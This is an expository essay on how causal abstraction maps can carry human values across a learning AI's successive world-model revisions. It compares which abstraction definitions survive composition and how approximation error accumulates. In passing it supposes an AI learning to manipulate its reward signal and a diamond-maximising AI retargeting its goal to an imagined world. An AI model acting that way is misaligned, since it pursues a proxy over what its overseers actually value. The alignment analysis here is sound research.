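# Composing causal abstractions across successive revisions of an AI's world model

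## Why values may have to pass through several world models

A world model is a system's internal account of which states its surroundings can be in and which state tends to follow when the system acts. An AI that keeps learning may replace its world model many times, but the people it should serve stated their values in terms of their own, much coarser model. One proposal for connecting the two is to link each new AI model to the previous one with a kind of map called a causal abstraction. Applying these maps in sequence translates a state in the newest model into a state in the human model, which can be ranked using the original values.

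### Why an AI's model keeps changing

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probabilities with which an environment moves from state to state under each action. It proves that a capable enough agent must contain one, whether or not its designers put it there. An agent is capable enough if, for goals of up to n steps in sequence, its chance of success is always at least 1−δ times the best possible. An algorithm can recover any transition probability P from such an agent's choices alone, to within the square root of 2P(1−P)/((n−1)(1−δ)). If a transition happens half the time and the agent performs perfectly, the algorithm recovers the probability to within 0.1 using goals of 51 steps, and to within 0.05 using goals of 201 steps. Longer plans need a better model, so an AI that grows more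 capable will have a more accurate one.

The proof assumes a finite, fully observed environment whose rules never change, and it concerns accuracy within a fixed set of states. Some current systems also change the states themselves. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, built an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games in which the player must work out the objects, rules and goal from pixels. The agent keeps a description of objects, types and relations in ordinary language, and a Python program that predicts the next state. When a prediction fails, it rewrites the program. When the same action on the same type of object has mixed effects, it looks for a distinction that its model lacks. With this loop, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.4% on the benchmark's measure of efficiency relative to human players, up from 1.5% without it. Repeatedly revising basic concepts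 thus already works, at least in small worlds. The games provide a reward, so the agent can relearn its goal in the vocabulary of each new model, but no comparable signal exists for human wellbeing.

### Utility functions and ontological crises

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for better, and it can only take outcomes that some model describes. In *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026), an agent's utility depends on the values of the variables in a causal model. The essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that human values have the same form. People care about trees, cars and the happiness of strangers, all of which they infer from sense data rather than observe directly. They also want the strangers to actually be happy, not just look happy. This raises a puzzle about someone who values the happiness of ghosts, because the preference is clear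 within that person's model but may correspond to nothing outside it.

The term "ontological crisis" comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent faces one when it replaces its ontology (the kinds of things and states its model contains) and its old goal may have no definite meaning in the new one. De Blanc's example is an agent that uses classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. In a quantum ontology, atoms are not clearly defined objects, so the agent no longer has an obvious way to evaluate a state. The LessWrong wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* describes a similar experience in humans, in which a believer loses faith in God and has to rebuild the aims that depended on it.

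De Blanc considers avoiding the problem by defining the utility function over the AI's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes, but finds this unsatisfactory. The AI's builders care about what it does to the world, and any reward signal is a proxy that the AI may learn to manipulate.

Forbidding the AI to change its ontology works no better. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, imagines an AI with unlimited computing power that is meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The AI can only consider universes made of indivisible classical atoms, but experiments then reveal nuclear physics. The simplest hypothesis it can still consider is that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, simulates nuclear and quantum physics and feeds the result to the AI's camera. The AI therefore tries to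 maximise diamond in the imagined world outside that computer. Arbital adds that the same difficulty can arise without new physics, when an AI finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and that this is likely to happen much sooner.

The remaining option is translation. De Blanc handles a single revision by constructing a map from the new states back to the old ones and applying the old utility function to the result. We need some definitions to extend this to a long series of revisions and to require that the maps respect cause and effect.

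### Causal models and the commuting square

A causal model consists of variables and equations or probabilities that describe how each variable depends on others and what happens when something outside the model sets some of them. Background variables have causes outside the model, and a context is an assignment of values to all of them. In a model with equations, the context determines the values of all the other variables. An intervention sets one or more variables to chosen values, regardless of their usual causes. Formally, it replaces the equation for each of those variables with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged.

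An abstraction map is a function that takes each state of a finer model to a state of a coarser one. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) uses the example of a gas, where the finer model tracks some 10^22 molecules per litre and the coarser one has only aggregate properties such as temperature and pressure. Many such functions exist, and most would discard the information that matters. The coarser model is a causal abstraction of the finer one only if its predictions under intervention match the finer model's predictions after the map has been applied to them.

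In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) explain the condition as requiring two procedures to give the same result. The first is to perform an intervention in the finer model and translate the outcome into the coarser model. The second is to translate the intervention into its counterpart in the coarser model and perform it there.

```
finer model:     before  ---- act ---->  after
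                   |                       |
               translate               translate
                   v                       v
coarser model:   before  ---- act ---->  after
```

Acting in one model and then translating the result into the other must give the same result as translating first and then acting in the other model. In mathematical terms, the square commutes. Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, reviewed the definitions published up to then and found that all of them rest on this requirement, in exact or approximate form. The definitions differ in what else they require of the map, for instance whether every coarse variable must have a counterpart in the finer model. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) states the same condition for mechanisms, that the mechanism and the map can be applied in either order with the same result.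 Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call the corresponding equation "the fundamental rule of abstraction". They also report that the field has no consensus on which of its closely related definitions suits which situation.

### A treatment described by three models

In an invented medical example, let M_0 be the human model, whose variables people first used to state their values. Its variables are treatment, which a patient either gets or doesn't, and the patient's wellbeing W, which is 0 or 1. Utility equals W.

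The AI's successive models are M_1, M_2 and so on, and the map t_k goes from the states of M_k to those of M_(k−1). M_1 replaces the human model's wellbeing variable, W, with pain and mobility, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The map t_1 gives W = 1 when pain is at most 3 and mobility is at least 5, and W = 0 otherwise. M_2 replaces pain and mobility with the more detailed variables inflammation i, nerve signal n and stiffness s, again from 0 to 10. The map t_2 gives pain = min(10, i+n), where the minimum keeps pain on its scale, and mobility = 10 − s. Both maps leave the treatment unchanged.

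Substituting t_2 into t_1 gives the combined map from M_2 to M_0: W = 1 exactly when i+n is at most 3 and s is at most 5. Take the state i=1, n=1, s=4. It becomes pain 2 and mobility 6, which becomes W = 1, so its translated utility is 1. For a chain of any length the translated utility of a state x of M_n is

U_n(x) = U(t_1(t_2(...t_n(x)...))),

where U is the original human utility function. If all the scales use whole numbers, 60 of the 1,331 combinations of i, n and s come out as W = 1, and the translated utility makes no distinction among them. A patient with no symptoms at all counts the same as one with i=1, n=2, s=5.

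Everything so far translates states, but whether M_0 is a causal abstraction depends on what the models predict when somebody acts. Suppose M_0 predicts W = 1 for every treated patient and W = 0 for every untreated one. Suppose also that M_2 makes the predictions in the table, and that M_1 agrees with them at its own level.

| Case | M_2 predicts | After t_2 | After t_1 | M_0 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
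| Typical patient, no treatment | i=4, n=3, s=7 | pain 7, mobility 3 | W = 0 | W = 0 |
| Typical patient, treatment | i=1, n=1, s=4 | pain 2, mobility 6 | W = 1 | W = 1 |
| Patient with damaged joints, treatment | i=1, n=1, s=7 | pain 2, mobility 3 | W = 0 | W = 1 |

The square commutes for the typical patient but not for the patient with damaged joints. The failure is in the older link, between M_1 and M_0, since M_1 and M_2 agree with each other. The human model could be kept if its background variables distinguished the two patients, because it could then predict W = 0 in one context and W = 1 in the other. The stricter definitions in Beckers and Halpern require this, in the form of a map from the finer model's contexts to the coarser model's under which both routes agree in every context.

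Some interventions have no counterpart in a coarser model. A nerve block, for example, sets n to 0. Pain then equals i, which varies from patient to patient, so the nerve block doesn't correspond to setting pain to any particular value in M_1. Setting i and n both to 1 does have a counterpart, which is setting pain to 2. Beckers and Halpern meet the same problem in a model of 99 voters in three groups, where the coarser model keeps only each group's total and has no clear match for forcing one person's vote. They give each model a list of allowed interventions and require agreement only on those. This is a real restriction for an AI, because an AI with finer control over the world will have many actions like the nerve block available. The outcome of the nerve block can still be translated, since i=4, n=0, s=7 becomes pain 4 and mobility 3, and hence W = 0, but neither coarser model has a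 corresponding action with which to check that result.

### Refinements and other revisions

A revision replaces M_(k−1) with M_k. It is a refinement if the old model is an exact causal abstraction of the new one. The step from M_1 to M_2 is a refinement, at least for the treatment, because M_2 still represents pain and mobility, now as functions of more basic variables, and M_1's predictions about them remain correct.

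A revised model can have a map back to the old concepts without being a refinement of the old model. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of total blood cholesterol, which researchers once regarded as a cause of heart disease. In experiments with diets that raised or lowered it, some researchers found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease and others that it reduced it. The later model splits total cholesterol into two types, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. The map from new to old simply adds the two numbers. Yet two diets can raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and have opposite effects on heart disease. No equation from total cholesterol to heart disease can correctly predict the effects of both diets, so total cholesterol no longer works as a cause, even though it is still a well-defined quantity.

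Many revisions are probably like this one. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that gives up the models it believed in when it observes something none of them can explain. Their example is a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led locals to breed them. If the new model predicts the surplus of cobras and the map carries the variable for the number of cobras over unchanged, the governor's old model cannot be an exact abstraction of the new one, because the two predict different effects of the bounty. The same goes for any revision that corrects a false prediction about something the old model already described. Exact refinement is possible only when a revision adds detail without correcting anything.

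Other revisions disturb the concepts themselves.

- **Merging.** Imagine a different successor to M_1 that replaces pain and mobility with a single score, mobility plus 10 minus pain. A score of 14 can mean pain 2 and mobility 6, where W is 1, or pain 6 and mobility 10, where W is 0. No function of the score gives W back.
- **Dropping.** A better model may contain no ghosts. A map could still send every new state to "no happy ghosts", but the value placed on their happiness would then never favour one action over another.
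- **Redrawing.** An AI that wants diamonds and learns about neutrons must decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. Arbital calls the general task "utility rebinding" and compares it to the human question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, once one sees persons as made of cognitive parts that chimpanzees partly share. Here the map has to settle a question of value, although it looks like a piece of engineering.

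*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that writers had treated many problems as one, though they differ in difficulty and need different methods. Changes of granularity are one broad category in the thesis, and the mathematics of causal abstraction fits that category best.

### What a chain of maps has to satisfy

Suppose now that an AI has gone through n revisions and has a map for each. Three things about the combined map then matter.

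1. **Does it qualify as a causal abstraction?** Each link may satisfy some definition without the whole chain satisfying it, so the answer can depend on which definition one picks.
2. **How large is its error?** Abstraction error is the distance between the coarser model's prediction and the finer model's prediction after translation. Its cost depends on where it falls: a mistake of one point in pain is harmless at 7, but at 3 it can turn W from 1 to 0.
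3. **Do the values stay the same?** The translation may change the ranking of outcomes although nobody has decided to change the values, which is value drift. Whether people who had learned about inflammation and nerve signals would still want W, as they first defined it, is a further dispute that no property of the maps can settle.

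## Proofs about exact abstraction: which definitions survive composition

Every definition of causal abstraction contains the commuting square, and commuting squares stack. The square that links M_2 to M_1 fits on top of the square that links M_1 to M_0:

```
M_2:   before  -------- d -------->        after
         | t_2                               | t_2
         v                                   v
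M_1:   before  ------ ω_2(d) ------>       after
         | t_1                               | t_1
         v                                   v
M_0:   before  ---- ω_1(ω_2(d)) ---->      after
```

Here d is an intervention on M_2, and ω_k matches interventions on M_k with interventions on M_(k−1). If both small squares commute, every route from the top left corner to the bottom right gives the same result, so the large rectangle commutes too. The same holds for any number of squares. So when a definition fails to survive composition, the failure must come from its other requirements, such as which interventions it covers and where ω_k comes from.

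Rubenstein and colleagues proposed the weakest of the definitions below, and Beckers and Halpern tightened it in four steps.

### Exact transformations

Write P_k(d) for the probabilities that M_k gives to its states after intervention d, and t_k(P_k(d)) for the resulting probabilities of the translated states. Rubenstein and colleagues call M_(k−1) an exact transformation of M_k if some matching ω_k satisfies

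t_k(P_k(d)) = P_(k−1)(ω_k(d)) for every allowed intervention d on M_k.

The matching must be surjective, meaning that every allowed intervention on the coarser model is the counterpart of at least one on the finer model. Otherwise, the coarser model could contain actions that nobody can carry out. The matching must also preserve order, meaning that if one intervention adds settings to another, its counterpart must equal the other's counterpart or add settings to it. Someone who has already treated a patient can then ask in either model what an additional operation would do. The nerve block from the medical example has no valid match, so the list of allowed interventions must exclude it.

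Exact transformations are closed under composition, which is Lemma 5 of the paper. The proof takes one line:

t_1(t_2(P_2(d))) = t_1(P_1(ω_2(d))) = P_0(ω_1(ω_2(d))).

The first equality uses the link from M_2 to M_1, and the second uses the link from M_1 to M_0. The composition of two surjective maps is surjective, and the composition of two order-preserving maps preserves order. Repeating the argument covers a chain of any length.

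The lemma assumes that both links refer to the same M_1, including its probabilities. A learning AI can easily violate this. Suppose it adopts M_1 while it believes that no patients have damaged joints. The human model predicts W = 1 for every treated patient, and M_1 gives this outcome probability 1, so the older link is exact. The AI then encounters patients with damaged joints, and by the time it builds M_2, it expects one treated patient in ten to have them. M_2 links exactly to an updated M_1 with the same expectation. M_2 and the updated M_1 now give W = 1 probability 0.9 for a treated patient, while the human model still predicts it with certainty. Each link was exact when somebody checked it, but the older link refers to the original M_1 and the newer link refers to the updated one.

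### Why a weak guarantee is easy to pass on

Beckers and Halpern object that exact transformations can connect unrelated models. Their Example 3.4 takes two arbitrary models, gives all the probability in each to a single context, and allows only the empty intervention, so each model reaches only one state. One map sends every state of the first model to the state that the second model reaches, and another map does the same in reverse. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, because the equation has to hold for only one intervention and one state.

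The first model might describe tides in a harbour and the second a hospital patient. By Lemma 5, a chain from an AI's medical model through the tide model to the human medical model is exact from end to end. Its combined map sends every combination of inflammation, nerve signal and stiffness to the same human state, so the translated utility is constant and the AI has no reason to prefer one outcome over another.

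This definition composes easily because it constrains the coarser model only for allowed interventions and for states that have positive probability. If a guarantee covers only one case, composing any number of links preserves it but does not extend it to other cases. Closure under composition is therefore necessary for a chain, but it is little evidence that the chain is useful.

### Uniform transformations

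A uniform transformation has to be exact whatever the probabilities. For every distribution over the finer model's contexts, there must be a distribution over the coarser model's contexts that makes the transformation exact. Beckers and Halpern prove that this is equivalent to a condition that doesn't mention probabilities. Let M_k(u, d) be the state that M_k reaches in context u after intervention d. There must be a map g_k from the finer model's contexts to the coarser model's contexts such that

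t_k(M_k(u, d)) = M_(k−1)(g_k(u), ω_k(d)) for every context u and allowed intervention d.

Their Theorem 3.9 states that uniform transformations are closed under composition. They leave the proof to the reader, and it has the same form as before:

t_1(t_2(M_2(u, d))) = t_1(M_1(g_2(u), ω_2(d))) = M_0(g_1(g_2(u)), ω_1(ω_2(d))).

This removes the problem with changing probabilities. The human model that predicts W = 1 for every treated patient fails the uniform definition from the start, because some distributions contain patients with damaged joints. A human model that passes will keep passing however the AI's estimate of the number of such patients changes.

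Beckers and Halpern write that the uniform definition excludes the two unrelated models of Example 3.4, but it doesn't exclude them with the maps as printed. If g_k maps every tide context to the one medical context in use, both sides of the equation equal the same medical state in every case, so the tide model can still be an intermediate model in the chain.

They find two further problems themselves. One involves two models, each with two variables, a switch and a lamp. In the first model, the switch determines whether the lamp is on. In the second, the wire is cut, so the two variables are independent. Suppose the allowed interventions on the first model set the switch, and those on the second set both switch and lamp to the same value. If the matching ω_k pairs "set the switch to 1" with "set both to 1", the two models are uniform transformations of each other, even though the switch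 affects the lamp in only one of them. Because ω_k can be chosen freely, it can hide a causal difference.

In the other problem case, the coarser model has a variable that the finer model lacks. The map always sets this variable to 1, so the coarser model can behave in any way when the variable is 0. The ghosts in the previous section are an example. A map that sends every state of a new, ghost-free model to "no happy ghosts" can satisfy the uniform definition, even though the human model also has states with happy ghosts, which no state of the new model maps to.

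### Tau-abstraction: reading interventions off the map

The next definition, tau-abstraction, takes its name from the Greek letter that Beckers and Halpern use for the map between states. It removes the free choice of matching by deriving ω_k from t_k. Let S_k(d) be the set of all states of M_k that agree with intervention d, whether or not the model's equations ever produce them. For "set pain to 2", this is every state in which pain is 2. The counterpart of d is the coarser intervention e for which

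t_k(S_k(d)) = S_(k−1)(e).

At most one e can satisfy this, and if none does, d has no counterpart. The medical example shows all the possibilities:

- **Setting i and n both to 1** leaves mobility free and gives pain 2. The counterpart is "set pain to 2".
- **Setting n to 2** allows any pain from 2 to 10. This is neither a single value nor the full range, so there is no counterpart.
- **Setting n to 0**, the nerve block, allows any pain from 0 to 10, depending on i. Its translated states are all the states of M_1, so the rule gives it the counterpart "do nothing".

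The last answer is wrong as a prediction, because the nerve block lowers the typical untreated patient's pain from 7 to 4. Tau-abstraction allows for such cases, since its list of allowed interventions can exclude them.

M_(k−1) is a tau-abstraction of M_k if three conditions hold. First, the map t_k must be surjective, so that every coarse state corresponds to at least one fine state. Second, there must be a surjective map g_k between contexts that satisfies the equation for uniform transformations. Third, the coarser model's allowed interventions must be exactly the counterparts of the finer model's. Surjectivity excludes the tide model, whose states all map to one medical state, and the ghost-free model. A chain of tau-abstractions therefore breaks at a revision that removes something the human model contains, whereas a chain of uniform transformations would continue without revealing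 a problem. A visible break seems preferable for a system meant to preserve values.

Beckers and Halpern give no composition theorem for tau-abstraction, but one follows from the definition. Suppose that d has counterpart e under t_2, and that e has counterpart f under t_1. Then

t_1(t_2(S_2(d))) = t_1(S_1(e)) = S_0(f),

so f is also the counterpart of d under the combined map. The derived matchings compose wherever both have an answer. The maps on states and contexts stay surjective, and the equation carries over exactly as it did for uniform transformations. Tau-abstraction is therefore closed under composition, provided that both links use the same list of allowed interventions for the middle model.

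That proviso matters because different people or programs may check the links at different times. Suppose the link from M_2 to M_1 covers two interventions, treatment and setting pain, while an earlier check of the link from M_1 to M_0 covered only treatment and setting mobility. Each link satisfies the definition with its own list, but the chain is guaranteed to hold only for treatment. Even two long lists may share only the option of doing nothing.

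A short list of allowed interventions also weakens the guarantee within a single link. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, a model in which the switch controls the lamp and one in which the lamp controls the switch are tau-abstractions of each other, because doing nothing doesn't show which controls the other.

### Strong and constructive abstraction

Strong abstraction also removes the choice of which interventions to list. The finer model's list must contain every intervention that has a counterpart under the rule, and the coarser model's list must contain every possible intervention on that model. With these lists, the coarser model must be a tau-abstraction of the finer one.

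Strong abstraction is a demanding condition. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 pixels and a coarser model that keeps only the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The two halves share 2,500 pixels, so the counts can't differ by more than 2,500. Setting one count can therefore limit the other, so the coarser model is a tau-abstraction but not a strong one.

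In another of their examples, the finer model has an object's mass, velocity and height, and the coarser model has its kinetic and potential energy. If the mass is fixed at any positive value, suitable velocities and heights can still produce all energies, so the rule matches "set the mass" with "do nothing". But changing the mass while keeping velocity and height the same changes both energies. As with the nerve block, a strong abstraction has to cover this intervention, so it fails.

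Constructive abstraction is strong abstraction with the added requirement that the finer variables fall into separate clusters, one for each coarse variable, possibly with some variables left over. Each coarse variable then depends only on its own cluster. In the voting model, a group's total depends only on its members' votes. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common form in practice.

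Any map of this form breaks down into three operations:

1. **Dropping variables** removes the leftovers.
2. **Merging variables** bundles each cluster into one variable whose values are combinations of the old ones.
3. **Merging values** treats some of these combinations as the same, as when t_1 sends every combination of low pain and good mobility to W = 1.

The coarser model cannot express interventions on a dropped variable, or on only some of the variables that were merged together. Merging values maps several interventions to one, which is safe only if they all have the same effects when described using the coarser model's variables.

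### Two constructive links that don't compose

Constructive abstraction is the strictest of these definitions, but taken literally, it does not survive composition. A small example shows why. A switch B, a lamp A and the brightness C of a room are each 0 or 1, and somebody outside the model decides the position u of the switch.

- **M_2** has the equations B = u, A = B and C = A.
- **M_1** treats lamp and switch as one variable Y, whose values are pairs (lamp, switch). Its equations are Y = (u, u) and C = the first part of Y.
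- **M_0** has only the lamp Z and the brightness V, with Z = u and V = Z.

The map t_2 sends (a, b, c) to ((a, b), c), and t_1 sends ((a, b), c) to (a, c).

Both links are constructive. Under t_2, an intervention has a counterpart if and only if it sets both the lamp and the switch or neither, whether or not it also sets the brightness. The two models agree on all of these interventions. For example, setting the lamp to 1 and the switch to 0 gives a bright room in both. Under t_1, every intervention on M_1 has a counterpart, since setting Y to (a, b) corresponds to setting Z to a, and the models again agree. In both links, every intervention on the coarser model is the counterpart of at least one on the finer model.

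The combined map sends (a, b, c) to (a, c), so it ignores the switch. The states of M_2 in which the switch is 1 include every combination of lamp and brightness, so together they translate into all four states of M_0. By the rule, the counterpart of "set B to 1" is therefore "do nothing". But if u = 0, doing nothing leaves the lamp off and the room dark, while setting the switch to 1 turns on the lamp and brightens the room. M_0 would have to predict both results for the same context and intervention, which is impossible for any choice of equations and context map. The combined map is therefore not a strong abstraction, and so not a constructive one.

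M_2 has 27 possible interventions, counting the empty one, because each of its three variables can be set to 0, set to 1 or left alone. They divide as follows.

| Variables that the intervention sets | Number | Carried through both links? | Does M_0 predict the result under the combined map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; C; A and B; all three | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| A; A and C | 6 | No | Yes |
| B; B and C | 6 | No | No |

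Neither link is wrong about the switch. "Set B to 1" has no counterpart in M_1, so the first link omits it and the second link never covers it. The problem appears when someone discards M_1 and reads the matching off the combined map, which gives "Set B to 1" a counterpart that neither link established. In terms of the three operations, t_2 merges variables and t_1 merges values, but together they amount to dropping a variable that has effects.

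Beckers and Halpern show that the same fault occurs in single maps, as with the mass of the falling object, and their proof of composition covers only uniform transformations. Lorenz and Tull avoid the fault by requiring an abstraction to specify how interventions match, as well as the state map. They give other reasons for this choice. In neural networks, one concept may be spread over many variables, and they also want to allow interventions that do more than fix a value.

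### Guaranteeing only what every link carries

The repair is to keep the matchings and chain them. An intervention on M_n is covered if it has a counterpart in M_(n−1), that counterpart has one in M_(n−2), and so on down to M_0. The proof for tau-abstraction applies unchanged to covered interventions, so the human model predicts their results exactly. In the lamp example, this guarantee applies to the 15 interventions in the first row of the table but not to the other 12.

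If every link in the chain is strong, each intervention on the human model M_0 has at least one counterpart in M_1, which has at least one in M_2, and so on. Every intervention a person can consider therefore corresponds to at least one intervention on the AI's latest model, however long the chain grows.

The interventions lost in composition are those on the AI's model. Suppose the human model has two variables and each revision splits every variable into two that sum to the old one. After one revision the AI's model has 4 variables, so there are 16 choices of which ones to set. There are 256 choices after two revisions and 65,536 after three. Only four ever carry through to the human model: setting nothing, everything beneath the first human variable, everything beneath the second, or everything. Every other choice fixes part of a sum and leaves the rest free, so it fails to carry over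 at some step in the chain.

In the medical example, interventions can be lost at either link. Setting n to 2 has no counterpart in M_1. Setting i and n both to 1 maps to "set pain to 2" in M_1, but pain 2 is compatible with both values of W, because W also depends on mobility, so the rule for the link to M_0 again gives "do nothing". For a patient with pain 7 and mobility 6, though, reducing pain to 2 changes W from 0 to 1. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover giving an effective painkiller, which is the sort of action people would want to discuss with a medical AI.

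Counting variables exaggerates the problem in some respects. Most of the 65,536 choices would be strange things to do, and what matters is how many of the AI's useful actions the chain covers. The human model may also be right about an uncovered action. In the lamp example, it is right about half of the uncovered interventions, as comparing M_2 with M_0 directly shows. But that comparison gives up the advantage of a chain, which is that we only have to check each revision against the model just before it.

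As with the nerve block, people can still translate and rank the outcome of an uncovered action, but they have no prediction of their own to compare it with. If the AI may use only covered actions, it gives up much of what its better model makes possible. If it may also use uncovered ones, people have to rely on its predictions for the actions their own model can't express.

### Definitions built to compose

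Category theory studies how things compose. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, where any two arrows that meet end to end combine into a third and every object has an arrow to itself that changes nothing. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that exact transformations compose and that every model is an exact transformation of itself, so causal models form a category with exact transformations as arrows. Lorenz and Tull point to 2021 work by Rischel and Weichwald that uses category theory to study how abstractions compose, and especially how bounds on their errors combine.

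*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) and the 2026 paper by Lorenz and Tull both describe an abstraction as a natural transformation. In this approach, a causal model has a diagram of which mechanism feeds into which and a rule that turns the diagram into probabilities. A natural transformation is a family of maps, one for each variable or group of variables, that makes every square commute. Stacking commuting squares gives another commuting square, so natural transformations compose, and this definition doesn't need the separate proof of composition that other definitions do.

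Lorenz and Tull found a gap in the 2025 version, which assumes that there is only one way to get from one set of variables to another if each mechanism appears at most once. But in a model where X causes Y, one can get from X to Y either by computing Y from the given X, or by discarding that X, generating a new one and computing Y from it. They repaired the definition and showed that the result covers only some constructive abstractions, although the 2025 paper presents a general equivalence.

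Their own framework is based on queries, which are questions that one can put to a model, such as what happens when someone sets a certain group of variables. They distinguish two kinds of abstraction by the direction in which queries travel:

- A **downward abstraction** assigns to every query about the coarser model a query about the finer one. For an AI's chain, it takes something a person might do and traces it down to the newest model.
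- An **upward abstraction** assigns queries about the finer model to queries about the coarser one, but may leave some without a counterpart. It takes something the AI might do and follows it up towards the human model, as far as it goes.

Both kinds are closed under composition. The matching in an upward abstraction is partial, meaning it need not have an answer for every query. The repair in the lamp example requires this kind of matching.

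Lorenz and Tull prove that constructive abstraction, as they formulate it, is a downward abstraction for queries of the form "set these variables", with the condition that the coarser model's inputs correspond to all of the finer model's inputs. Two links that meet this condition compose into one that also meets it, so constructive abstraction in their sense is closed under composition. In the lamp example, the combined abstraction maps Z to the cluster of lamp and switch, so "set Z" becomes "set both lamp and switch". The definition places no requirement on setting the switch alone. The state map is the same as before, and the only difference is that the chain now includes the clusters.

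The same reasoning covers two other notions in the paper. Interchange abstraction considers only interventions that set a variable to the value it would have had under some other input. This suits neural networks, where arbitrary values may never occur in practice. Counterfactual abstraction requires the models' answers to match on questions that compare several interventions in one context, for example whether a patient who recovered after treatment would have recovered without it. Both notions match queries in a fixed form, which is preserved when two links are combined.

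Constructive abstraction in this sense also preserves combinations of interventions, so the counterpart of one intervention followed by another is the first one's counterpart followed by the second's. Composing two maps with this property gives a map that also has it, so the combination of two covered actions is itself covered at every level of the chain.

Mechanism-level abstraction is a stricter notion that requires the two models to agree in their mechanisms as well as their results. Each mechanism in the coarser model must correspond to a particular part of the finer model that does the same job. If mechanisms may be random, no mechanism in the finer model can serve two in the coarser one. Suppose a hidden step in the finer model feeds two coarse variables. If each coarse mechanism had its own copy of the step, the copies could produce different results, whereas the original produces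 only one. Lorenz and Tull report that the main examples of constructive abstraction in the earlier literature, including the voting model, meet this stricter standard. They leave open whether most practical cases do.

Mechanism-level abstractions also compose. If one link replaces each mechanism of M_0 with a part of M_1, and the next replaces each mechanism in that part with a part of M_2, their composition assigns a part of M_2 to every mechanism of M_0. With such a chain, one could identify the part of the newest model that replaces the human model's equation for wellbeing.

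Finally, some links apply a reversible transformation to the finer model's state and then cluster the resulting variables, so a concept can be spread across many of the original variables. Each link of this kind is an upward abstraction, so a series of them composes to an upward abstraction. But the combined link may no longer have the form of one transformation followed by one clustering, because each revision inserts a new transformation between the clusterings.

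| Definition | Closed under composition? | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Yes | Both links use the same middle model, with the same probabilities and allowed interventions |
| Uniform transformation | Yes | As above, but the probabilities may change |
| Tau-abstraction | Yes | Both links use the same list of allowed interventions on the middle model |
| Strong abstraction, with interventions read off the combined map | No | The guarantee holds for interventions that every link carries |
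| Constructive abstraction, with interventions read off the combined map | No | As for strong abstraction |
| Downward and upward abstraction | Yes | Both links use the same queries about the middle model |
| Constructive, interchange and counterfactual abstraction, as downward abstractions | Yes | The chain keeps a record of which finer variables belong to each coarse variable |
| Mechanism-level abstraction | Yes | Every link matches individual mechanisms as well as results |

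## Proofs about approximate abstraction: how error accumulates

The composition theorems for exact abstraction require links with no error. A revision that corrects a false prediction cannot produce such a link, so most links in a learning AI's chain will be approximate. Whether small errors add up to a fairly small total depends on how one measures them.

### Two small errors that combine into a large one

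*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) gives an example with two air conditioners, A and B. The room's temperature runs from 1 to 100, and each air conditioner has 100 settings, all equally likely when nobody intervenes. In the most detailed model, M_2, the probability of temperature n is proportional to 1/n² if both air conditioners are at setting 100, to 1/n³ if only A is, and to 1/100^n if A is at any other setting. M_1 leaves out B's influence by averaging over its settings. M_0 leaves out A's influence as well. If somebody sets both A and B to 100, the models predict the following temperatures.

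| Model | 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| M_2 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| M_1 | 83% | 14% | 3.5% |
| M_0 | 99% | 1% | 0.035% |

A common measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the finer model gives outcome x the probability p(x) and the coarser model gives it q(x), the divergence is

D(p, q) = the sum over all x of p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

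The divergence is 0.22 between M_2 and M_1, 0.39 between M_1 and M_0, and 1.52 between M_2 and M_0. If errors added, the last figure would be at most 0.61.

This happens because the KL divergence weights each outcome by its probability in the finer model. M_0 gives temperatures of 4 or more about a hundredth of the probability that M_1 does. This mistake has little weight in the comparison of M_1 with M_0, because M_1 gives such temperatures a probability of only 3.5%. M_2 gives them a probability of 17%, so the mistake counts for much more in the combined comparison of M_2 with M_0.

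Rischel and Weichwald prove that the gap has no upper limit. For any small ε and any large K, there are three distributions for which the divergence at each step is less than ε and the direct divergence from the first to the third is more than K. Their proof starts with three distributions over the whole numbers whose probabilities shrink like 1/x², 1/x³ and 1/2^x. From 1/x² to 1/x³, the terms of the divergence behave like ln(x)/x², whose sum is finite. From 1/x³ to 1/2^x, they behave like x/x³, or 1/x², whose sum is also finite. Directly from 1/x² to 1/2^x, they behave like x/x², or 1/x, whose sum is infinite. Blending the two outer distributions with the middle one can make the divergence at both steps arbitrarily small while the direct divergence stays infinite. Cutting all three off at a large enough x then gives a finite example.

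This matters because people use the KL divergence to judge abstractions. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) note in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that two methods, by Zhu and colleagues and by Kekić and colleagues, average this divergence over interventions. Good scores from such a method on two successive links don't guarantee a good score on the combined map.

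### The Jensen-Shannon distance

Rischel and Weichwald's alternative is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares both distributions with their average, m = (p+q)/2:

d(p, q) = the square root of ½D(p, m) + ½D(q, m).

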